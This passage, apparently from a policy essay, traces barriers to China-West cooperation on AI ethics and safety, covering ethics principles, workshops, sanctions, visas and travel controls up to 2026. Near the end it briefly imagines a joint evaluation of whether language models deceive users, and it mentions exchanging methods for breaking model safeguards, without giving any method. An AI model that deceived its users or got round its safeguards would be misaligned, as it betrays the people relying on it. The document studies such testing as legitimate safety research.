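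By 2019 the text had become somewhat less Western. In the introduction to version 2, the IEEE had given Shinto and Confucian thought as examples of Eastern ethics. In the first edition, published in 2019, it added the School of Mo, an ancient Chinese school of philosophy, with its name in Chinese characters (墨家). Someone familiar with Chinese philosophy probably asked for this addition, but it is a very small change to a document of almost 300 pages. The chapter on classical ethics, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes, recommended "ethical pluralism" as a possible way to counter the dominance of liberal thought. The list of general principles still began with internationally recognised human rights.

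### Traces in the 2018 white paper

The white paper on AI standards that the China Electronics Standards Institute oversaw in 2018 is better evidence that EAD mattered in China. Its discussion of ethics does not mention EAD, but several passages in the excerpts that Ding translated for DigiChina closely resemble the summary of EAD's first version.

| Topic | EAD, version 1 | White paper |
|---|---|---|
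| Basic aims, in order | Human rights; maximum benefit to humanity and the natural environment; fewer risks and negative impacts | Human rights; maximum benefit to humankind and the natural environment; fewer technological risks and negative social impacts |
| Misuse | Education and awareness to reduce it | Education on ethics and safety so that society guards against it |
| Inference | Trivial data can reveal what a person would not wish to share | AI can deduce what citizens are unwilling to disclose |
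| Consent | Asks how to redefine consent | Calls for a new definition of informed consent |
| Software for the individual | Asks whether a person could have an "algorithmic guardian" | Proposes an "algorithmic agent" to manage a person's consent |
| Industry | Lacks an ethical culture and needs to include stakeholders | Engineers tend to ignore ethics, and companies are not used to considering stakeholders |

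Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, since many writers on AI were worried about privacy and misuse in 2017. The first is less likely to be one, because the same three aims appear in the same order, including the unusual pairing of humanity with the natural environment. The drafters very probably consulted EAD or something based on it. The English wording is Ding's, and a translator who knows EAD may unintentionally use its phrases, but he is unlikely to have invented the order of the aims or the algorithmic agent.

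All the EAD passages in the table also appear in the executive summary, the part that the IEEE's members were translating. The timing is also consistent with the drafters having used the translation. But drafters who read English did not need it, so the white paper is stronger evidence of EAD's influence than of the Chinese version's.

Besides copying, the drafters added a principle that companies should accept supervision of their algorithms but could keep core parameters secret, which suits an industry worried about its intellectual property. They also warned that government departments could do harm by misusing citizens' data. This warning goes against the impression Karachalios gave, because limits on the state's use of data are a political matter as well as an ethical one.

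The Chinese standards experts took less from EAD on safety. They wrote that AI could make decisions with unforeseen consequences, and that its design goals should match the interests and morals of most humans. But their section on safety issues omits EAD's argument that the danger grows with a system's capability and its warning about adding safety late. The parts of EAD that most clearly reached them were about ethics and privacy. This is another reason not to treat the translation as a success for engagement on AI safety.

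The drafters also noted that no shared agreement on AI existed and urged China to strengthen international cooperation and promote universal principles and standards for safety. However, a white paper is advice to officials and companies, and its borrowings from EAD do not show that any Chinese developer changed a product as a result.

### The formal standards committee

Chinese organisations had a much stronger position in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the Huawei-chaired international committee on AI standards that first met in Beijing in April 2018. Countries take part in SC 42 through their national standards bodies, which vote on the texts, so China had a formal say there. More Chinese volunteers would not have given China a formal say over EAD, because experts joined the IEEE's Initiative as individuals.

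Ding thought that AI might become the first area of technology in which China succeeded in setting international standards. SC 42 alone would have suggested nearly the opposite of what he concluded about Chinese engagement from the Asilomar conference and the safety grants. But SC 42 was set up for AI standards in general, and a seat on it is weak evidence of how much work a country's experts do on preventing serious harm.

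The white paper gives a plainer reason for the difference. It describes standardisation as a key point in industrial competition and advocates common standards to stop the largest companies from locking in users through their own software platforms. A Chinese company that stayed away from SC 42 risked having to build its products to rules its competitors had written, but it ran no such risk by ignoring EAD. DigiChina published the white paper excerpts alongside an essay by Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*.

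## Mistrust, language and values as explanations, 2019–2022

Commercial interest may explain why Chinese companies joined the standards committee, but not why scholars in China and the West had so little contact on AI safety. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) attributes the lack of contact to mistrust, and much of that mistrust to misunderstanding.

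The paper is itself a closer form of contact between the two sides than the attendance and signatures that Ding counted. Three of its five authors worked at Cambridge. The other two worked in Beijing, Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the philosopher Zhe Liu at Peking University. But the paper is mostly about ethics and governance, with only two paragraphs, near the end, on the risk of catastrophe from future systems more capable than humans.

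### The workshop behind the paper

The paper drew on published research and a two-day workshop in July 2019. According to CSER's *Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI*, the workshop was invitation-only and aimed partly to connect existing efforts at "trust-building dialogue between China and the West". Participants came from Cambridge, Bath, Peking, Fudan, Keio and Hong Kong universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

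The paper acknowledges that so small a group could not represent the range of views in each region. It is especially concerned with mistrust between the United States and China, yet it lists no American university among the participants. Scholars who accept an invitation to discuss trust probably already believe that more of it is possible. The paper also reports partly on its own authors. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, names Yang Liu of Cambridge as a co-organiser of the workshop and Zeng, Zhe Liu and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh as participants. A workshop like this can suggest what the barriers are, but it cannot show which matter most.

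### The barriers they found

The paper begins with years of political tension between Washington and Beijing, which had encouraged people to describe AI as a race. Some American officials had made matters worse. In 2019 the State Department's director of policy planning called the rivalry with China a fight with "a really different civilization". Many people also believed that Eastern and Western philosophy lead to irreconcilable values, above all on privacy. The paper adds more concrete worries, including the political influence of American technology companies and the use of AI in China to track Uighurs.

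According to a footnote in the paper, several people at the workshop had attended or heard of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI whose organisers excluded Chinese participants. At some events, "what should be done about China" was a main concern. The paper gives no names, dates or numbers, so outsiders cannot check how common this was. The meetings also concerned strategy towards China, which Western hosts have an obvious reason to discuss in private, so they do not show that the organisers of AI safety meetings turned Chinese researchers away. Still, Chinese scholars who hear of such meetings have less reason to trust later invitations.

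The paper deals more briefly with the practical barriers, which were distance, immigration restrictions and language.

### The one-way language gap

Language is a much higher barrier for English speakers than for Chinese researchers. Andrew Ng, the only guest from a Chinese institution at Asilomar, said in a 2017 interview quoted in the paper that Chinese researchers usually speak English and can follow work published in it, while English speakers are much less likely to have access to work within the Chinese AI community. The paper gave the example of the 2017 book by Tencent and CAICT, which received little coverage in English. It also noted that many Asian scholars are not fluent in English. It offered no figures on how many researchers read the other side's language, so the size of the gap is unknown.

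The language gap explains why Ding had to search for Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence, and why Western readers could believe that nobody in China was discussing the subject. It does less to explain why so few of the Asilomar attendees and grant winners were Chinese. By Ng's account, Chinese researchers could have read the call for proposals, though they would still have had to apply in English.

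Translations can also mislead. In its 2017 plan, the State Council set a goal for 2030 that one paper translates as becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Some English versions, including DigiChina's, used "the world's primary AI innovation center". Chinese has no articles, so the translator must choose between "a" and "the". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the AI industries by 2030.

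The softer reading comes from people at the workshop and from Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, who had an interest in making the plan sound harmless. It is a fair translation, but the plan was still competitive, since it also sought a "first-mover advantage". Not everyone has adopted the softer reading. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by Rebecca Arcesati for MERICS, a German institute that studies China, still gives the goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center".

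Even an accurate translation sometimes needs a note. In a translation of draft Chinese rules on AI ethics, CSET explained that China's "social organizations" must register with the government and that the Party or a state body oversees them. A Western reader who took them for independent charities would misjudge whom they could speak for.

### The case for cooperating despite disagreement

The authors' case for optimism starts from the claim that misunderstanding undermines trust more than people suppose, and fundamental disagreement less. They argued that claims about Eastern and Western values rarely come with evidence, and that each label covers many changing traditions. A month after the workshop, funding agencies in Germany, France and Japan put an initial €7.4 million into research on "human-centred" AI and stressed that they "share the same values". Times Higher Education's *New research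 alliance cements global split on AI ethics* (2019) presented this as a split with the United States and China. This supports the authors' argument, because a grouping of Japan with Europe and the United States with China does not follow the division into East and West. The authors did accept that some disagreements run deep, such as those over the relation between the individual and the state.

They then argued that countries do not need to agree on everything. Cultures may weigh the trade-offs in healthcare differently, and each can set its own rules for medical AI. Agreement matters far more for systems that one region builds and another uses, and for military AI, where machines that act faster than people can judge might escalate a conflict.

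The paper argued that where agreement is necessary, people can reach it without sharing the same reasons. It drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about principles still settle particular cases, and the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which groups support the same norm for different reasons. It mentioned the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a precedent. Countries with different philosophies did agree on that treaty's text, but the precedent is weaker than it looks because none of the countries with nuclear weapons, whose behaviour most needed to change, has joined.

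The last part of the argument concerns power, since even a good agreement is useless if governments and companies ignore it. The authors answered that international networks of experts had changed policy on Cold War arms control and on the ozone layer. They also cited Google, which chose not to renew its contract for a Pentagon project on analysing footage after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter. They had no comparable example from a Chinese company, but MERICS describes a partial one. In 2019, users of the face-swapping app ZAO objected to its handling of their data, and regulators quickly ordered its parent company to take corrective action. That pressure worked through the state, so it is a poor model for changing the state's own behaviour. The authors conceded that they had not fully analysed such questions of power.

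### Privacy and social credit

Privacy was their main example of a misunderstood difference. In November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to meet data privacy standards, and it had investigated 683 that year. The next month another ministry listed 41 apps that had to change. Yet Westerners often assume that China has lax rules on personal data. Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China, in turn, tend to treat the United States as typical of the West, and so overlook Europe's different ideas and laws on privacy.

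However, all these enforcement cases were against apps, while Western concern is largely about the state. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compared China's national AI principles with the European Union's and found a difference on this point. The European principles cover privacy from both governments and companies, while the Chinese ones cover only privacy from companies and malicious outsiders. The Chinese state keeps full access to personal data. Westerners who think China has little privacy protection from the government are therefore right, although they would be wrong to think it has no privacy protection at all.

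Fung and Etienne's explanation for this is weaker than their comparison, because a government's policy doesn't always reflect its people's values. They wrote that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's access, and traced this to a Confucian tradition of trust in rulers. But in a 2019 survey cited by MERICS, more than 70% of respondents were worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. Someone also sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that year for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won.

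The paper's other example was China's social credit system, which Western journalists and politicians had described as a single score that the government uses to control every citizen. According to research cited in the paper, it was a patchwork of separate platforms, and most of the scores came from financial institutions. Many of its measures were meant to tackle fraud and corruption in local government, and some components, such as blacklists, already existed in the United States. The authors still expected there to be real reasons for concern, both then and as the system developed.

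Correcting the myth removes one bad reason for mistrust, but accurate information does not always build trust. Arcesati reported that several leading Chinese AI companies, including Megvii and SenseTime, had links to the development of software for tracking ethnic minorities. A Western researcher who learned this would probably become more reluctant to work with these companies.

### Wong's objection and the authors' reply

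In *What Should We Share?* (2009), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had already criticised the idea of shared norms that each culture supports in its own way. He held that if one party breaks a shared moral norm, the others must be able to condemn it legitimately, and he doubted that such norms could meet this condition.

If each culture may interpret a norm for itself, a government can make the norm fit almost anything it does. Wong called such norms "open". If the meaning is fixed and only the justifications differ, every culture still contains rival traditions, and one may justify a norm that another rejects. Chinese culture, for example, includes several schools of Confucianism as well as Daoism and Zen. Appeals to self-interest could avoid this problem, but if a government then ignored a rule that would have benefited it, others could call it foolish but not wrong. Such norms would be "thin",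 with no real moral content. Wong suggested that cultures should look for shared values instead.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm becomes more robust when people can justify it from several philosophical positions. They gave human rights as an example, since Western and Buddhist thinkers can both support them despite very different ideas of the person. They agreed with Wong that it would be worrying if a norm had little content, or if one culture tried to use practical arguments to impose its values on others.

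This answers the charge of thinness better than the charge of openness. Extra justifications may strengthen people's attachment to a rule, but they do not settle what the rule means. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), a commentary on human rights and AI, describes the risk that a malicious actor could excuse violating privacy by claiming that the local culture does not value it or holds a conflicting value.

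Norms about safety may be easier to pin down. Engineers who disagree about the nature of the self can still run the same test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and compare the results. The paper also suggested that agreements to avoid threats to safety and security might be an easier starting point, because every culture cares about both.

### The Beijing AI Principles

By 2019, Chinese and Western institutions had published AI principles that were similar in much of their wording. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a set of 15, on 25 May that year, and Tsinghua University, Peking University and an industry alliance endorsed them the same day. In the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's English text, developers should respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights",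 reduce bias and make systems more reliable and controllable, while governments and institutions should cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race". *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) cited the principles as evidence of common ground, though one of its authors, Yi Zeng, had led their drafting.

The last principle, which is the closest to AI safety, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. This is only a sentence of encouragement, but the Chinese drafters kept the subject in their final text, while the IEEE had left its chapter on general intelligence out of *Ethically Aligned Design* two months earlier.

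Danit Gal, who had led the IEEE Initiative's outreach from Beijing, was by 2020 an associate fellow at one of the Cambridge centres that had supported the workshop. In an essay that year for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, she called it a "western misconception" that China lacked debate about AI ethics. She wrote that the discussions had unprecedented government support and that Chinese principles largely matched those elsewhere. The main exception was harmony, an idea from Chinese philosophy which here means that humans and machines should evolve together rather than compete. She is plainly right that the debate existed, but her conclusion that there were "more similarities than differences" is harder to assess, because institutions can use the same words for different things.

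### Similar words and similar commitments

Fung and Etienne found many such cases in the national principles that an expert committee wrote for China's science ministry in June 2019. The European text says AI "must" be fair, while the Chinese one says developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". Fairness in the European text concerns people who may suffer discrimination because of gender, ethnicity or disability, whereas in the Chinese text it is more about upgrading all industries, reducing gaps between regions and preventing data monopolies. Fung and Etienne still thought the two sets were complementary and recommended adopting both.

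Arcesati was more suspicious of the vocabulary. In the national principles, she wrote, "human rights" does not imply liberal democratic values, and "societal security" means stability as the Communist Party defines it. She thought human-machine harmony might even signal an intention to prepare the public for more monitoring, though this reading is speculative. Zeng gave a different reason for valuing harmony, saying that principles centred only on humans would suit neither nature nor a future in which machines might become conscious.

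Zhu (2022) recounts in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* that Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and officials approved, but others would not accept the word "harmony" or the Chinese phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind". All 193 member states eventually adopted "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" instead. Hardly anyone could object to this phrase, which makes it close to what Wong meant by a thin norm. The negotiators did keep a related line about not threatening the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the environment.

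Specific positions are more informative than general principles. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but not on developing or producing them, so someone who knew only that China backed "a ban" would have badly overestimated the agreement.

Laws are an even better guide. By January 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the most influential Chinese rules on AI came from the internet regulator, which was mainly concerned with AI's role in spreading information. The science ministry's work on ethics principles and review boards had less immediate influence. Similar wording in two institutions' principles therefore shows that they recognise the same problems, but not that they have made the same commitments. That depends on whom the rules bind and whether anyone can enforce them against the government.

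### Incentives as a rival explanation

Arcesati mainly argued that state and company incentives undercut the principles. The Chinese government often supports AI companies and is also a major customer, so a company that promises ethical AI may earn much of its money from the police. Baidu, Tencent and Megvii had all published ethical codes, but few companies had turned them into procedures. Megvii set up an ethics committee, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined. Arcesati noted that the gap between principles and practice exists everywhere, but thought it was especially wide in China. But she also wrote that many of the scholars sincerely wanted to make AI beneficial and to overcome political tension with the West.

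This is a serious challenge to the 2020 paper, because better translation does not change what a company earns from selling surveillance equipment. American companies have their own incentives. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, that any race was "between U.S. tech companies", and that he feared people were using the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving too fast. If so, some misunderstandings last because people benefit from them, and exchanges between scholars will do little to remove them.

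### What 262 Chinese articles discussed

Zhu's review lets readers check some of these claims against what Chinese scholars wrote for one another. Zhu searched China's main academic database for "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020 and found 328 articles. Zhu discarded 66 as irrelevant and coded the other 262 by the issues they raised and the solutions they proposed.

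| Rank | Issue (count) | Proposed solution (count) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privacy (99) | Structural reform, such as ethics reviews and audits (73) |
| 2 | Equality (95) | Legislation (69) |
| 3 | Human agency (88) | Defining values (64) |
| 4 | Responsibility (58) | Ethical principles (52) |
| 5 | Security (50) | Accountability (45) |
| 6 | Freedom (49) | Shared governance (39) |
| 7 | Autonomy (42) | Technical solutions (39) |
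| 8 | Unemployment (41) | Training and education (37) |
| 9 | Legality (39) | International cooperation (23) |
| 10 | Transparency (37) | – |

The issues support Gal and the 2020 paper. Privacy ranked first, contrary to the belief that Chinese people do not care about it. Human agency, which ranked third, included questions about general intelligence and what would happen if machines surpassed humans. Security is harder to interpret because nearly half of its entries were about national security.

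The dates support Ding. Of the 328 articles, 289 appeared in 2020, 36 in 2019 and only three earlier. When Ding published his report in March 2018, even a Western reader fluent in Chinese would have found almost nothing under this phrase in these journals. Zhu cautioned that some scholars write about "governance" instead of "ethics", and that the search left out work from company institutes such as Tencent's. But most of the academic debate that Westerners later overlooked did not yet exist in 2018.

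The articles also fit the one-way language gap. European texts were by far the most frequently mentioned official guidelines. The EU's data protection law had 43 mentions and its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI had 40, compared with 21 for China's national principles. Chinese scholars were clearly following European policy, whether in English or in translation.

Few of the scholars who read foreign rules called for international cooperation. It was the least common solution, proposed in at most 23 of the 262 articles, which Zhu found particularly worrying given the tension with the United States. The scholars may have had little interest in cooperation, or they may have been writing for a Chinese audience and so proposed things that Chinese officials and companies can do by themselves.

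Zhu also found that the scandals in the articles were mostly foreign. Google appeared 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21, while the most frequent Chinese company, ByteDance, appeared eight times. The articles contained very little about the Chinese government's use of facial recognition or social credit. Zhu suggested that scholars may have avoided controversy at home, or that journals may have filtered out criticism. In either case, Wong's condition for a shared norm would be only half met, since scholars could use the norm to criticise Google but not their own police.

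Only seven of the articles had an author from the natural sciences, mathematics or engineering. The review therefore provides almost no evidence about the engineers who would have to do technical safety research with Western laboratories.

### What became of the recommendations

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommended joint research, more translation, conferences that move between continents, and exchanges for doctoral students and young researchers. They could build on an existing China-UK research centre, which Cambridge and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had launched with a formal memorandum in November 2019, according to *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019), from Zeng's research centre in Beijing. The memorandum committed the two institutions to more than a co-written paper would have.

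Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh took up translation themselves, as joint editors of a series. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development* lists five documents in two volumes:

- the Beijing AI Principles
- China's national AI governance principles
- guidance from the World Health Organization on tracking contacts of people with COVID-19
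- a Chinese survey report on facial recognition and public health
- the 2020 paper itself, in English, Chinese and Japanese

Official texts in both languages are useful, but five documents are very few compared with the 328 articles Zhu found. All five except the health guidance came from groups Zeng belonged to, and none was a technical paper on AI safety.

Some joint research followed, mainly on culture. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* reports that the institute's China centre and a Cambridge centre held an online workshop in August 2020 on ideas about AI in classical Chinese literature. The authors had welcomed plans to hold two leading machine learning conferences in Ethiopia in 2020 and South Korea in 2021, but the pandemic forced both online. They knew of only one fellowship programme devoted to AI ethics and governance, at the Berggruen centre, and it is unclear whether any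 joint doctoral programme followed.

Tsinghua University helped to organise another workshop in 2021, and Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh chaired one on 9 December 2022. CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) calls the series annual, although it held three meetings in four years. By the 2022 meeting, the series had grown well beyond China and the West. The programme in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* lists eight invited speakers, including a Brazilian diplomat, the chairman of Russia's commission on AI ethics and an official from UNESCO's Beijing office. Zeng was the only person on the programme who worked at a Chinese institution.

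## Visas, sanctions and security laws as barriers, 2017–2026

Since 2017 both governments have added rules that limit contact, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Better translation and more workshops do not help a researcher who cannot get a visa, an export licence or permission to leave the country. These rules explain very little of what Ding found, because nearly all of them took effect after the events he counted. They better explain why contact might have stayed low after 2018.

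### China's foreign NGO law

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations came into force on 1 January 2017. It covers foreign foundations, charities and think tanks that work in mainland China, and it puts the police in charge of supervising them. A foreign organisation must either register an office sponsored by a Chinese government body or work through a Chinese partner that files each temporary activity with the authorities. It may not fund political activities. Chinese groups may not accept money from a foreign organisation that has neither registered nor filed.

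Article 53 of China's overseas NGO law exempts exchanges between universities and between scientific research institutes, which fall under other rules. Cambridge could therefore sign its 2019 memorandum with the Chinese Academy of Sciences without registering as an NGO. An American foundation that wanted to fund an independent safety group in Beijing would not be exempt.

Some people who want more safety research in China worry that even a lawful grant could backfire. If a Western donor spent millions on Chinese safety groups, officials might see an attempt to slow China down in a technology they consider strategic, and come to distrust the whole subject. People with this worry think Chinese researchers need to develop the case for safety themselves, and that foreigners can help more through unofficial dialogues and public demonstrations of dangerous model behaviour than through money. The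 worry rests on a prediction of how officials would react, and their growing concern about loss of control makes them somewhat less likely to dismiss safety as a foreign idea. But the law does not define "political activities" precisely, so a cautious Chinese group has good reason to refuse foreign money.

### Prosecutions and visas in the United States

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. It created no new offences, and many of the cases against academics were about whether they had told American funders of their Chinese posts and grants. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022, a year after his arrest, and the department ended the Initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, the official who announced the decision,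 said the Initiative had helped to create a "harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Writing a paper with a Chinese colleague was generally legal from 2017 to 2026, but the possibility of being criminally charged for a mistake on a disclosure form deterred researchers.

President Trump's proclamation of 29 May 2020 bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military ends. Undergraduates are exempt. The government did not publish a list of the organisations, so applicants often could not tell in advance whether the ban applied to them. CSET estimated in 2021 that the ban could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students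 a year. President Biden kept the ban in force.

A Chinese researcher who cannot get a US visa can still write a paper with an American by email, but misses the years in a shared laboratory where such partnerships often begin. US visa policy has also been hard to predict. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields or with links to the Communist Party. Three months later President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

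### China's data and espionage laws

Two Chinese laws of 2021, on data security and personal information, restrict what data organisations can send abroad. "Important data", a category that regulators define sector by sector, needs a government security assessment before it leaves the country. Organisations can send personal information abroad by one of several routes, depending on its amount and sensitivity. Xinhua's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025) describes further rules that require organisations to notify the people concerned and obtain their separate consent.

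Most safety research needs neither personal information nor "important data". In March 2024 China's internet regulator exempted data produced in academic cooperation from its rules on data exports, provided it contains neither. A set of invented test questions would normally qualify, while a log of real users' conversations with a chatbot would not. Caution seems to have spread further than these rules require, though outsiders cannot be sure. In March 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, told foreign subscribers that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference proceedings and some other collections. Western researchers who wanted to know what Chinese scholars were writing about AI lost access to some of that work while interest in it was growing.

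China's revised counter-espionage law took effect on 1 July 2023. The earlier version covered state secrets and intelligence, and the new one adds other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests", which it does not define. It applies to both foreigners and Chinese citizens. The law does not forbid safety research or talks with foreigners, but a researcher who tells an American colleague how to break the safeguards of a model that Chinese ministries use can't rule out being accused of espionage. Such findings are among the most useful that safety researchers could exchange.

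### The Entity List reaches AI developers

The US Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It had included some Chinese universities for years. The Commerce Department added AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii in October 2019, over the surveillance of Uighurs, and more universities, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, in 2020, as Columbia University's *Developments in Economic Sanctions & Restricted Parties* records.

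In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, added Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) to its Entity List. Both were unusually active in international discussions of safety. Zhipu regularly sends people to safety meetings, and BAAI had released the Beijing AI Principles and holds a safety forum at its yearly conference. BIS listed Zhipu and nine related companies in a rule effective on 16 January, accusing them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). According to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), effective on 25 March, BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American goods for military modernisation, and had developed large models and advanced chips for defence.

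Neither rule gives enough detail for outsiders to check the accusations. The Beijing AI academy called its listing unjustified and pointed to its open research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). This does not answer the charge, because an institute can take part in safety dialogues and also work for the military.

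Both entries require a licence for every item covered by American export rules, including ordinary goods as well as advanced chips, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal. For BAAI, the requirement extends to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. A committee drawn from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a listing is likely to outlast the dispute that led to it.

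The list restricts goods, software and technology but does not forbid contact. BIS says in its published answers that companies may join research projects with listed universities as long as the work is "fundamental research", meaning research whose results the participants intend to publish and have not agreed to restrict. But in an older set of answers, *What is the Entity List?*, BIS warns that even permitted dealings carry a "red flag".

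American universities have responded cautiously. USC and the University of Georgia's *Export Control* page both require staff to submit every collaboration with a listed institution, and every visitor from one, for vetting. The University of Maryland's *FAQs for Consolidated Restricted Entities Lists Screening Tool* adds that some institutions not yet on any list may still be a security risk. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the exclusion for fundamental research does not cover collaborations with listed parties, which is stricter than BIS's own position. A professor there would probably drop a project that BIS would allow.

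Since October 2025, the start of the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research that involves any institution on its "Section 1286" list, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. The list names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Researchers can still use other funding to work with these institutions, but a laboratory that depends on Pentagon grants may avoid such collaborations altogether because it is hard to show which grant paid for a shared student or computer.

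### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, mistook one US list for another. Their handbook said the conference could not provide "peer review, editing, and publishing" to organisations under US sanctions, and linked to a database of them. According to the Wired report *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the database included the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged military ties. The rule would have shut out Zhipu and BAAI, as well as Huawei and Tencent, whose researchers regularly present at NeurIPS.

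The Chinese response was quick. Senior researchers resigned from roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology condemned the organisers for bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026), and it also announced a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

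The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reported that the organisers apologised the same day and changed course. Under the corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference refuses only "Specially Designated Nationals", a much narrower group with whom Americans may not do business at all, and anyone it believes is affiliated with them. Being on the Entity List is not grounds for refusal. The corrected text still wrongly places the office that keeps the sanctions list in the State Department rather than the Treasury.

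For about two weeks, Chinese researchers faced a ban that American law did not require. Volunteers and administrators imposed it to avoid breaking rules they did not fully understand. The quick reversal limited the direct harm, but researchers at listed companies now know that one line in a handbook can exclude them.

### Chinese controls on travel

Chinese limits on travel by AI specialists are harder to document because officials have mostly not published them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited unnamed people who said important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Reuters repeated the report in *China Restricts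 Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

By September the restrictions had reportedly reached families. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a second Bloomberg report, says that founders of well-known start-ups are among the people affected, and that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives need approval even for short trips. It adds that this is not a blanket travel ban and that the rules may differ between families. Earlier controls had mainly applied to managers of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some top scholars.

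A published regulation also took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), as translated by Sinocism, allows the commerce ministry and other national authorities to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on these bans, whereas bans for crimes abroad last from six months to three years. The authorities must give written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

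Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the regulation narrowly. They write that it applies only after a violation and that nobody may lose the right to travel solely because of their job or employer. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg described must have another basis, because those approvals depend on a person's job. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was more worried. He told AFP (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) that officials can easily adjust what counts as a security offence, and that outsiders will learn how officials use the power only from actual cases.

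Even under the narrow reading, there is reason for caution. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether conversations, cloud storage or portable devices could transfer controlled technology across the border, and to review plans for joint research in advance. The American rules reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* similarly treat some conversations with foreigners as releases of controlled technology, so researchers on both sides can break an export rule by talking.

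These controls also make attendance lists even less informative than when Ding used one. A DeepSeek engineer missing from a Western safety meeting in late 2026 may have wanted to go but failed to get permission.

### A joint safety evaluation, step by step

Suppose an American university and BAAI want to write a test of whether language models deceive their users, run it on several models, and publish the results. The table shows how American export rules would probably apply to each step.

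| Step | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Discuss published papers and choose a research question | Lawful |
| Exchange drafts and code that both sides intend to publish | Lawful |
| Test openly published models, each side on its own computers | Lawful |
| Give BAAI an American server or laptop | Needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
| Send BAAI software that the university will keep confidential | Needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
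| Share secret test questions about weapons or hacking | Uncertain, and needs a licence if they contain controlled technology |
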